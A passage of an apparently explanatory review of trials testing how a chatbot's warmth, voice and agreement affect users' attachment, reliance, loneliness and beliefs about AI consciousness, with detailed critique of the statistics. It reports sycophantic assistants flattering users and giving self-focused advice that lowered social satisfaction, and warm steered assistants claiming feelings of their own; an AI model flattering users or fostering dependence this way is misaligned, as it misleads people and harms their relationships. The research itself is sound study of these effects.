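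Emotional topics lost their appeal in a similar way. In the first session, people who discussed their own lives found the assistant 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did. That lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, so it would have disappeared after about 12 sessions. Over the whole month, people who discussed their own lives rated the assistant 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group did. Memory made no difference to any of these ratings.

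Paying participants £12 an hour helped the trial measure how much people liked their assistant, because the late ratings include people who would otherwise have stopped using an assistant they found cloying. But it also makes the trial less informative about voluntary use, because people came back every day partly for the money.

Sadness at parting was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. Average answers to most of the weekly attachment questions fell between 42 and 50, just below the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing. A 6-point difference in that range does not mean that the typical user of a warm assistant felt intense sadness at parting.

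The change over time was smaller than the overall difference. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and by a further 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The two warm settings had an average λ of 0.75 and the two cold ones −0.75, so sadness rose by roughly 7 points in the warm groups and 4.4 in the cold ones between the first Friday and the last. Most of the rise would have happened without any warmth, and the extra rise with warmth was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

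Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that falling enjoyment and growing attachment are also normal in long human relationships. They argue that this case was different because people did not come to feel better understood. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. But users of the warm versions still felt about 10 points better understood on average than users of the colder ones, and the faster decline would have narrowed that gap by only about 2 points by the last Friday. A user of a warm version could reasonably find the relationship disappointing and still prefer it to a colder one.

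Topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, while warmth added 2.7 points. The gap between topics also grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of this reflects the questions used to measure reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the assistant and acting on its advice. People who discuss a policy topic such as rail fares get little advice to act on. Still, a developer who wants to limit reliance should probably consider what people use the assistant for as well as its tone.

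Warmth raised the stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 8.5, and emotional topics raised it by 7.4 points. In the single-session group, neither had a detectable effect when people answered the same question a month later, so one warm conversation is apparently not enough to change what people want from AI. Nobody followed the participants after the month to see whether those given warm versions actually used AI for company more often.

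### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Averaging the two warm settings hides a difference between them. To estimate the effect of each level, the team fitted a curve to the results:

f(λ) = aλ + bλ² + cλ³

Here f(λ) is the predicted difference from the unmodified assistant. If b and c were zero, every step in warmth would add the same amount. For engagingness, likeability and the attachment measures, a was positive while b and c were negative. With invented values of 12, −4 and −6 for a, b and c, the five settings from coldest to warmest would score −10, −6.25, 0, 4.25 and 2, rising to a peak at moderate warmth and then falling.

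Participants liked a moderately warm assistant best and became most attached to it. The trial had only one setting between the unmodified model and the warmest version, so its results don't show exactly where liking and attachment peak. They also don't show why the warmest version did worse. People may have found so much affection from a program insincere or tiring, or disliked the flattery that came with it.

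Commercial assistants had a median λ of about 0.28 in 2025, which is close to the peak of the curve. If they work like the one in the trial, making them slightly warmer would increase both their appeal and users' attachment to them. A trial that compared only λ = −1 and λ = +1 would have underestimated the effect of moderate warmth.

### The goodbye test

When participants could say goodbye to their assistant before its servers shut down, 44% did. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye.

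The choice was most common with moderately warm versions but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the average difference between the warm and cold settings was not significant (p = 0.389). Kirk and colleagues suggest that people with the coldest version were curious about how such a formal system would respond. If so, the test measured attachment in some groups and curiosity in others, which makes the comparison between versions hard to interpret.

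In the single-session group, 28% said goodbye, so much of the 44% in the four-week group may be politeness or curiosity. The remaining 16 points fit the idea that attachment grows with use, but they could also reflect differences between the groups. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those who faced the choice after a month had already shown unusual patience by attending for four weeks. The evidence on warmth is stronger because the settings were randomly assigned within each group. Warmth was related to the choice after a month of conversations but not after a single conversation.

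Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative toward the assistant afterwards. Only 42.1% felt more positive, compared with 59.7% to 68.0% at the other settings. A formal reply to a farewell evidently disappointed some people. But they were asked about their opinion of the assistant, not their mood, so the result does not show that a cold goodbye distressed them. The 15.8% is also only roughly 25 people, if about 44% of those who finished with the coldest version said goodbye.

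### Emotional and social health

Warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing after four weeks. In the revised paper, the difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (SD) for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and higher scores are better on both measures.

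These intervals exclude an average effect on emotional health larger than 0.05 SD in either direction, so that result would pass an equivalence test even with bounds that strict. For social health, they exclude an average harm larger than 0.02 SD and an average benefit larger than 0.10 SD. For this kind of use, warmth does not appear to make the average user substantially more or less lonely within a month.

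The narrow intervals rule out effects less securely than they appear to. The first version of the paper estimated effects of −0.02 SD on emotional health (interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 SD on social health (interval −0.04 to 0.13), so it allowed for a harm to emotional health twice as large as the revision does. The intervals also apply to the average of two warm settings against the average of two cold ones. Comparing one warm setting with one cold one would use half as many people and make the interval roughly 1.4 times as wide.

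An average near zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. If warmth lowered emotional health by one standard deviation in one user in fifty and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by 0.02 SD, well within either version's interval. In a product with 100 million users, one in fifty would be 2 million people.

The comparison cannot show whether using an assistant is better than not using one, because every participant used one. It also leaves out any effect warmth might have by leading people to use the assistant for longer, since the sessions had a fixed length.

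Warmth improved mood during conversations by about 2.5 points. According to the paper, participants rated their mood only before and after emotional conversations, so this result may not apply to other uses. In the analysis from the paper's first version, the improvement shrank by 0.12 points per session with warm assistants and by 0.04 points with cold ones, though the decline with cold assistants was too small to distinguish from zero. At those rates, the warm assistants would have lost about 1.5 points of their advantage by the twentieth session, so the benefit probably had not disappeared by the end of the month.

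More surprisingly, people who spent the month discussing their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The difference was 0.09 SD in the first version of the paper, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.17. The trial assigned topics at random, so this is evidence that the topic caused the difference, though the estimate is not very precise. Part of the difference may come from participants answering the questionnaire straight after their last conversation. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a failing relationship may rate the past fortnight more negatively than someone who has been debating taxes.

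Kirk and colleagues used the single-session group to test whether emotional conversations had harmed people or policy debates had helped them. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health as the single-session group. People who debated policy for a month did better than that group, by 0.16 SD in the first version of the paper and 0.09 SD in the revision. The revision still gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is centered near the old estimate, so the precision of the new one is unclear.

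The team thinks emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better for them. That is possible, but it depends on a comparison that was not randomised. The month-long participants also had a daily routine and a small income from the study, either of which might improve wellbeing. If so, the policy debaters may have benefited from these rather than from the debates, and emotional conversations may have done enough harm to cancel the same benefit. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to randomise people to one session or many, and include a daily task without AI.

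### One extra person in 23

The trial's most alarming figure comes from an analysis of individual participants. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, which gives four possible profiles. In the first version of the paper, the shares were as follows:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

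The team calls the combination of rising wanting and falling liking "decoupled dependency". In the revised paper, warm versions raised the odds of this profile by a factor of 1.28 compared with cold versions. The team also reports this as a number needed to harm of 23, a measure from epidemiology. It means that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would be expected to show the profile.

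The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. To turn an odds ratio into a number needed to harm, we also need to know how common the profile was with the cold versions. The two published figures fit together if that share was about 21%:

1. With the cold versions, the odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266.
2. With the warm versions, the odds are 0.266 × 1.28, or 0.340.
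3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a probability of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%.
4. The difference is 25.4% − 21%, or 4.4 percentage points.
5. The number needed to harm is 1 ÷ 0.044, or about 23.

The figure of 23 is this low partly because the profile is so common among people with cold versions. If only 2% of them had it, the same odds ratio would give one extra case in about 180 people.

The estimate is also imprecise. With about 800 people on each side, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 8.5 percentage points, or from one extra person in about 400 to one in 12. The trial used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase and so reach significance more easily. The estimate also changed between versions, from an odds ratio of 1.32 and one extra person in 20 in the first to 1.28 and one in 23 in the revision. The first version also reported one extra person in 12 among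 people who had both a warm assistant and emotional topics, compared with those who had a cold assistant and policy topics.

A bigger problem is that the profile depends only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking slips from 90 to 88 while their sadness rises from 5 to 8 counts as dependent, although they enjoy the assistant and barely miss it. Someone whose sadness stays at 95 all month may not count. Sadness also rose in every group, mostly in the final week, so many people could fit the profile just because the study was ending.

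The profile was less common than it would have been if liking and wanting had changed independently. In the first version's figures, liking fell in 42.5% of participants and wanting rose in 68.2%, so the expected share with both was 0.425 × 0.682, or 29%. The actual share was 23.4%, because liking and wanting tended to move together. These figures don't suggest a distinct group of people with a syndrome.

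The increase with warm versions also overlaps with the earlier finding that average liking fell with warm versions and rose with cold ones. Given that pattern, more people with warm versions were bound to have a falling trend. Warm versions also started with higher ratings, which left more room for a drop. A participant whose rating of a warm assistant drops from 80 to 75 can end up in the dependency profile, while one whose rating of a cold assistant rises from 60 to 62 cannot, even though the first participant still likes the assistant more.

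The team's analysis of trend sizes is better evidence. In the first version of the paper, the difference between the wanting trend and the liking trend was 0.44 to 0.65 SD larger in the conditions that resembled companionship. This supports the claim that warmth and emotional topics make wanting and liking diverge, but it does not establish that the result is dependency.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by a team under the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The review concludes that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Clinically, problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite conflict and harm. The British trial could not observe a loss of control, because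 the researchers set the schedule. It did measure wellbeing, and warmth had no detectable effect on it.

Attachment is a more plausible name, though the evidence for it is also incomplete. Dolan explains that in classic attachment theory, people want to stay close to the attachment figure, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffer when separated from it. The trial's sadness question covers separation, and its questions about reliance partly cover seeking help. None of the attachment questions covered whether the assistant gave people the confidence to do other things, such as going to the sports club.

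Losing an assistant can still cause committed users serious sadness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that after Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role play feature, users' posts became sadder and contained more language suggesting poor mental health. In a related study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. These people had chosen a companion and built a relationship with it, so their reactions show what strong attachment looks like, but not how many users of an ordinary warm assistant would develop it. The profile in the British trial is more accurately labelled "wanting more while liking less" than dependency, and the figure of one extra person in 23 is not a count of people harmed.

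### Friend, tool or conscious being

Warmth had its largest reported effect on how people saw the assistant. On a scale from tool to friend, participants with warm versions rated theirs 14.5 points closer to friend, though most people still saw the assistant as more of a tool. The ratings barely changed after the first week, so people seem to have settled on a view quickly, while liking and sadness changed slowly.

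The effect extended to beliefs about AI in general. At the end of the month, participants rated how conscious AI assistants seem and whether they really are conscious. They also rated whether AI can feel emotions, is aware of its own existence, is hurt by insults and is pleased by thanks. The warm versions raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11.0 points and the average of the other ratings by 4.9 points. Memory and emotional topics also made AI seem more conscious, by about 5 points each. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on these beliefs a month later.

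The five-point effect on whether people believed an assistant was conscious is smaller than the effect on whether it seemed conscious to them. This is to be expected, because an assistant can seem conscious to someone who doesn't believe it is, just as a film character can seem real. Most participants remained sceptical on both questions.

We can't attribute the shift to kindness alone. The steering vector also made the assistant simulate emotion and claim experiences of its own, and a month of hearing this probably influenced participants with warm versions. A kind assistant that plainly describes itself as software might leave these beliefs unchanged. The team measured the beliefs when the trial ended, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

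### Other users and other assistants

The participants were a cross-section of British adults, which is suitable for studying the average user but means that few were in serious difficulty. Before the trial, the team sorted people in both studies by their views on human-like AI and classed 56% as enthusiasts and 44% as sceptics.

Some groups responded more strongly whichever version of the assistant they used. In the first version of the paper, heavy users of AI scored 11 points higher on sadness at parting than people who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points higher on the likelihood of seeking AI companionship. People with poorer social health found the assistant less engaging but were more likely to want AI companionship in future. The study did not randomly assign these characteristics, so other traits, such as free time or an interest in technology, may explain the differences.

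For a developer, it matters more whether warmth affects vulnerable people differently. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether personal characteristics changed the effect of combining a warm assistant with emotional topics, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is only weakly reassuring, because about 400 people had this combination, and detecting differences between subgroups takes far larger samples than detecting average effects. A moderately worse effect on very lonely people could easily have gone undetected.

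The trial's model, Llama 3.1, is now far behind the best commercial systems. A more capable assistant might hold people's interest for longer because its replies would be less repetitive and better suited to them. That could slow the decline in liking and strengthen attachment. It might also give better advice and benefit people more. The effects could therefore be better or worse than those in the trial, and a lab would have to repeat it with its own model to find out.

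Sycophancy is a more basic problem for interpreting the results. It rose steeply with λ, so some of the attachment that looks like a response to kindness may be a response to agreement. The near-zero effect on wellbeing is also ambiguous, since kindness might have helped people while bad advice harmed them.

The policy debates offer a partial check because the assistant had a position to defend in them, which left it less room to endorse a participant's personal choices. If agreement with those choices caused most of the attachment, warmth should have increased attachment much more among people who discussed their own lives than among those who debated policy. The team's statistical model allows the effect of warmth to differ by topic, and the data are public, so other researchers can look for this difference without running a new trial.

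## Other trials that varied a chatbot's manner

Two other large trials varied an assistant's behavior and followed people for three or four weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab varied how ChatGPT spoke, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied how readily an assistant agreed with its users. Neither trial isolated the effect of warmth, but both measured changes in participants' social lives and provide evidence on whether people began to prefer an assistant to other people.

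### Text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 American adults used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for 28 days. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned both how participants communicated with it and what they talked about. A third typed to ordinary ChatGPT, another third spoke to a version instructed to behave more professionally, and the rest spoke to a version instructed to be more emotionally engaging. The engaging version was more responsive and more expressive, both in its intonation and in what it said.

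Within each of these groups, a third of participants could talk about anything. Another third received a personal prompt each day, such as one asking for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The rest received an impersonal prompt, such as one about how historical events shaped modern technology. The three forms of chat and three kinds of topic made nine groups of about 109 people each.

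Only the comparison between the two voices tests the effect of the assistant's manner. The text group used a different medium, and its version of ChatGPT had no special instructions about personality. The revised paper, as quoted in Forbes' *Emerging Research Reveals Psychosocial Twists About AI Chatbots And Human Minds*, reports that text conversations contained the most emotional content, from both the users and the model, so text was not the coldest condition. About 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, while nearly half typed to it at least a few times a week, so novelty may have affected the voice groups more.

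Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that participants had 31,857 conversations, slightly more than one per person per day. The researchers asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day, and they mostly did little more than that, averaging 5.32 minutes. A few people talked for much longer, averaging up to almost 28 minutes a day.

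Dropout is a serious weakness of the trial by Fang and colleagues. They enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 (39%) who completed the study, a far lower completion rate than the British trial's. The remaining groups may not be comparable because, for example, people embarrassed by an expressive voice in public might have left the engaging group, and people who find typing tedious might have left the text group.

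### How the trial's conclusion changed

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that both voices had benefits. Its main analysis predicted each person's final score from their starting score, age, gender, form of chat, topic and average daily time with the chatbot. The table shows the estimated differences between voice and text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

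| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | Coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All these estimates were statistically significant. A second analysis, which let the effect of each voice vary with time spent, suggested that the advantages shrank or reversed with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* therefore reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing when used briefly and with worse outcomes when used for long periods each day.

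The October 2025 revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) no longer supports this. It reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This applies to conversation topics as well as voices, so the revision also no longer supports the earlier finding that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent.

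The revised paper's abstract does not explain what changed in the analysis. The first version's adjustment for daily use could have produced much of the apparent benefit. The text group chatted for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice group and 6.16 for the engaging voice group. The voices may well have caused the extra use, in which case adjusting for it removed part of their effect.

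One can estimate roughly what the first analysis would have found without adjusting for daily use by multiplying the extra minutes by the coefficient for daily use and adding the result to each estimate. Fang and colleagues plot daily use in minutes. If the coefficient is also per minute, the neutral voice's effect on loneliness becomes −0.04 + 1.21 × 0.03, or about zero, and the engaging voice's effect becomes −0.03 + 1.81 × 0.03, or +0.02. For emotional dependence, the apparent reductions become small increases of 0.05 and 0.07. This arithmetic holds whether or not chatting for longer makes people lonely or dependent, because it only describes how leaving time spent out of a statistical model changes the estimates.

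The p-values in the paper's first version also look too small. Starting scores predicted final loneliness so well that the unexplained spread between people should have been only about 0.37 points. With about 327 people in each group, a difference of 0.04 points would then have a p-value of about 0.16, but the first version gives 0.005. Perhaps the analysis counted several records from each person as if they came from different people, which would exaggerate its precision, although the paper describes it as a model of scores in the fourth week.

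The revised result indicates that an engaging voice did not make these participants much lonelier or less lonely than a neutral one within a month. It does not rule out a small effect of voice and manner. By the same rough calculation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of about 0.08 points (0.1 standard deviations) between two of the three forms of chat, and it could easily have missed an effect half that size.

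### Why the link with heavy use is not a randomised result

In both versions of the paper, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Headlines could easily present it as an experimental finding because it comes from a randomised trial.

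The link could therefore be confounded. For example, a break-up in the second week could make someone talk to ChatGPT for longer and also end the month lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this.

Existing feelings toward the chatbot are another possible cause. Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted ChatGPT and were socially attracted to it. Someone who is drawn to a chatbot may use it more and feel worse without it, even if the extra use has no effect.

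The revised paper, as quoted by Forbes, reports that people who were lonelier at the start, or who socialised less, did not go on to spend more time with the chatbot. This makes it less likely that the link arises simply because lonely people use chatbots more. But most participants stayed close to the five-minute minimum, so there was little voluntary use for loneliness to affect. The finding also can't rule out an effect from changes during the month.

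Data from the same research project show how much people's choice of voice or text can distort a comparison of the two. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found that most signs of emotion appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text users showed more such signs per message. The likely explanation is that people outside the trial chose voice when they wanted to chat and text when they wanted help with a task, not that voice made them more emotional.

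The average changes over the month are also hard to interpret. According to the first version of the paper, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups. Everyone used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could be responsible, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Support that people chose and support they were given

Some people who are given a chatbot with a warm persona don't want one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports short experiments on whether this matters. These were separate from the 28-day OpenAI and MIT trial, which the paper also analyzes.

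In two of these experiments, which had about 1,700 participants between them, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other, and they knew which. They chatted by text for five minutes with another participant, GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6. The human and AI partners were all instructed to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, the analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

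Before the conversation, participants in this research expected humans to offer more emotional support than AI (d = 0.43), but also to be more judgmental (d = 0.71). Differences in these two expectations were the best predictors of which partner they chose. Afterwards, people rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI. The researchers assigned partners at random, so they could compare AI with a human among people who had made the same choice. The choice itself was not random, so people who chose AI may differ from the others in many ways besides that preference.

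Researchers running a trial of warmth can check for a similar split by asking participants which manner they prefer before assigning one at random. Developers could also use the results to decide whether to offer warmth as a setting or make it the default.

People's ratings depended on their choice, but after five minutes with an AI, participants were more willing to choose one next time. This included those who had wanted a human, who evidently became less reluctant after a reasonably good conversation.

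The analysis of the 28-day trial also examined whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. A month of daily conversations shifted participants' preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. This is compatible with the revised null result, because a preference about whom to confide in is not one of the trial's four main outcomes. Someone can become more willing to confide in ChatGPT without yet feeling lonelier or seeing less of their friends.

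How confidently we can attribute this shift to the topic depends on which groups are compared. Personal prompts were assigned at random, so a difference between people who received them and people who didn't can be attributed to the prompts. But participants chose what to reveal in a conversation, so a difference linked to what they revealed could have another cause. For example, someone who told ChatGPT about a divorce may already have been losing confidence in their friends.

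### An assistant that agrees more, in the same tone

Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants the same instructions on tone, so their trial tested agreement and not warmth. The results can't show how a kind but candid assistant would affect users, but they are still relevant to warm products, many of which also agree too much.

The research consists of five studies with 3,075 participants, carried out between January and April 2026. In the first, 228 people reported what they wanted when they needed advice. They valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but valued practical information about equally from either source. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant. They rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support and on validation (d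 = 0.73), the two qualities that people in the first study had valued more from someone close to them. They also rated it higher on giving them certainty (d = 0.39), but did not find it significantly more informative.

The third study tested how talking to a sycophantic assistant affects what people expect from a later conversation with someone close to them. Its 592 participants named a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult, talked to an assistant, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic version, people expected to need somewhat more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. We don't know whether fewer of those conversations took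 place, because the study measured only expectations.

### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study assigned 1,364 Americans, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, to one of the three assistants or to no AI. About 84% of those with an assistant completed all twelve sessions, and 90% of those without one completed both surveys.

Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. Participants with the sycophantic assistant also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant.

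Participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, though the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. Neither assistant remembered earlier conversations. In the British trial, this feeling declined. The trials used different models, topics and schedules, any of which could explain the difference, so it is too early to say that people generally come to feel less understood by an assistant over time.

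Being understood by an assistant did not have the wider benefits that research associates with being understood by people. People with the sycophantic assistant did not become more intellectually humble or feel significantly better understood by other humans. Their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of the other groups with an assistant.

After three weeks, people whose chatbot agreed with them were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20, p = 0.022 after correction). A gap of that size would arise if about one person in five answered one point lower. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others (d = −0.03), so there was no measurable withdrawal.

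Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people's perceptions changed but their behaviour did not. In their account, an assistant that understands people without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. The narrower gap between feeling understood by AI and by humans statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomise that gap, and part of it is how well people feel understood by others. Someone who has had a frustrating week with friends will probably feel both less understood by others and less satisfied socially.

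Behaviour may also have changed in ways that a count of hours would not show. The sycophantic assistant's advice was less considerate of others and more self-focused, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow it. Some topics involved plans such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. A person who acts on bad advice about a friend can spend just as much time with that friend but enjoy it less. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. This is evidence against one version of the explanation, but it doesn't cover what people did over three weeks.

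Only the groups with an assistant reported on their social lives during the trial, so the satisfaction result also has no baseline without AI. The comparison shows that an assistant that agreed with users was worse for social satisfaction than a neutral one, but not whether a neutral assistant was better or worse than none.

Comparing these standardised effects with those of other trials requires care. For outcomes measured repeatedly, the team divided the difference between groups by the spread of participants' averages over the study. These averages vary less between people than single answers do, because a person's good and bad days partly cancel out. The same difference in points therefore gives a larger d than in a trial with one final questionnaire.

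### What people choose when they try all three

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, in random order and without labels, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

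The result shows the risk of selecting a persona by user preference. A company that ran this test and released the version users preferred would have picked the one that lowered social satisfaction in the three-week trial. Letting users choose among styles would not avoid the problem, since most would choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

But each conversation in this study lasted only three exchanges, and early appeal can fade, as it did with the warm assistants in the British trial. A better test would let people switch between versions over a month. If many who started with the sycophantic version later left it, first choices would overstate how much people want agreement.

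### Where the trials agree

| | British trial | OpenAI and MIT trial | Sycophancy trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner varied | Relationship-seeking, at five levels | Neutral or engaging voice, or ordinary text | Agreement, with tone held constant |
| Length | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Sample | 1,996 | 981 | 1,364 |
| Loneliness | No detectable effect on a score combining loneliness and social ties | No significant effect in the revised paper | Not a main outcome; social satisfaction was lower with the sycophantic version |
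| Dependence | More sadness at parting and somewhat more reliance with warm versions | No significant effect in the revised paper | Not a main outcome; the assistant came closer to friends and family as a source of advice |
| Main weakness | Sycophancy rose along with warmth | Only 39% of those enrolled completed it | The satisfaction result was exploratory |

None of the three trials found that a chatbot's manner had a large effect on loneliness or emotional wellbeing within a month. None found that it made people spend much less time with others, but only the sycophancy trial reports comparing that time directly between versions of the assistant that differed only in manner.

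All three trials offer some evidence that people can become more willing to turn to AI. In the British trial, participants who used warm versions said they were more likely to seek AI companionship. In the sycophancy trial, agreement from the assistant narrowed the gap between participants' preference for it and for people close to them. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the shift was associated with personal conversations, not with the engaging voice. Preferences about whom to confide in may therefore change sooner than loneliness, and a trial that measures only loneliness could miss that change.

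Attachment rose with warmth in the British trial, but the engaging voice in the OpenAI and MIT trial had no significant effect on emotional dependence. The voice may have been a weaker change than the steering vector, particularly if both voices expressed less emotion than ordinary text. The questionnaires also differed, and most scores in the OpenAI and MIT trial were near the bottom of the scale. Giving both sets of questions to the same participants would show whether the results differ because of the assistants or the scales.

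## Trials that compare using a chatbot with not using one

The trials described so far mostly compare one version of an assistant with another, so they can't show whether a warm chatbot leaves people better or worse off than no chatbot. Other researchers have compared chatbots with diaries, word games, strangers and people's usual habits, or paid users to stop using AI for a while. Their results range from quick relief to a small rise in loneliness.

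These trials give an idea of how much good or harm a chatbot does in total, but not of how much warmth contributes:

effect of warmth = (warm chatbot − no chatbot) − (detached chatbot − no chatbot)

Most of these trials estimate only the difference between using a warm chatbot and using none. Suppose that a warm chatbot leaves people 0.02 SD less lonely than no chatbot. That effect would be too small to justify selling it as a remedy for loneliness. But if a detached version would have left the same people 0.10 SD lonelier than no chatbot, they would still be 0.12 SD less lonely with the warm version than with the detached one.

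### Relief within minutes

The best-known evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each person to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to "Jessie", a chatbot built on GPT-3 and instructed to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Others talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Just before and just after, everyone completed a three-item version of the UCLA loneliness questionnaire, using a 100-point scale.

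| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, and better than YouTube. The advantage over doing nothing is clear, but the other two comparisons are much less certain. A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the chatbot's advantage over YouTube at 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 8. The difference between the chatbot and a human partner was only 0.4 points, with an interval from about −6 to 7, so either could have been considerably better.

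The groups were this small partly because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing question about the order of the questionnaires. The results held when the researchers included these people. Anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner got the disguised chatbot instead, so the assignment of partners was not fully random.

Participants felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had expected to. This could mean that people who would benefit from a chatbot don't try one. But people also felt better after watching YouTube than they had expected to, so some of their pessimism had nothing to do with AI.

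In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week, and their loneliness fell compared with a group who did not use it. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, adds that the benefit was temporary unless people used the chatbot for longer, and that it was larger for lonelier people. Lonelier people also have more room to improve on the scale.

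The team's next experiment comes closer to testing warmth than anything else in this research. It compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple bot that could do only basic tasks. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, the simple bot had no effect on loneliness and the unempathetic assistant reduced it slightly. The caring companion, which was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat, reduced it most. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the reduction, and more of it than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. However, the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not whether they felt heard, so people who already felt less lonely may have been more inclined to say that the chatbot had listened.

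Warmth therefore probably does relieve loneliness within minutes. That fits the British trial, in which warmer versions improved mood slightly more during a conversation.

### Loneliness after two or three weeks

Researchers who waited longer before measuring loneliness found less benefit. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a preregistered trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

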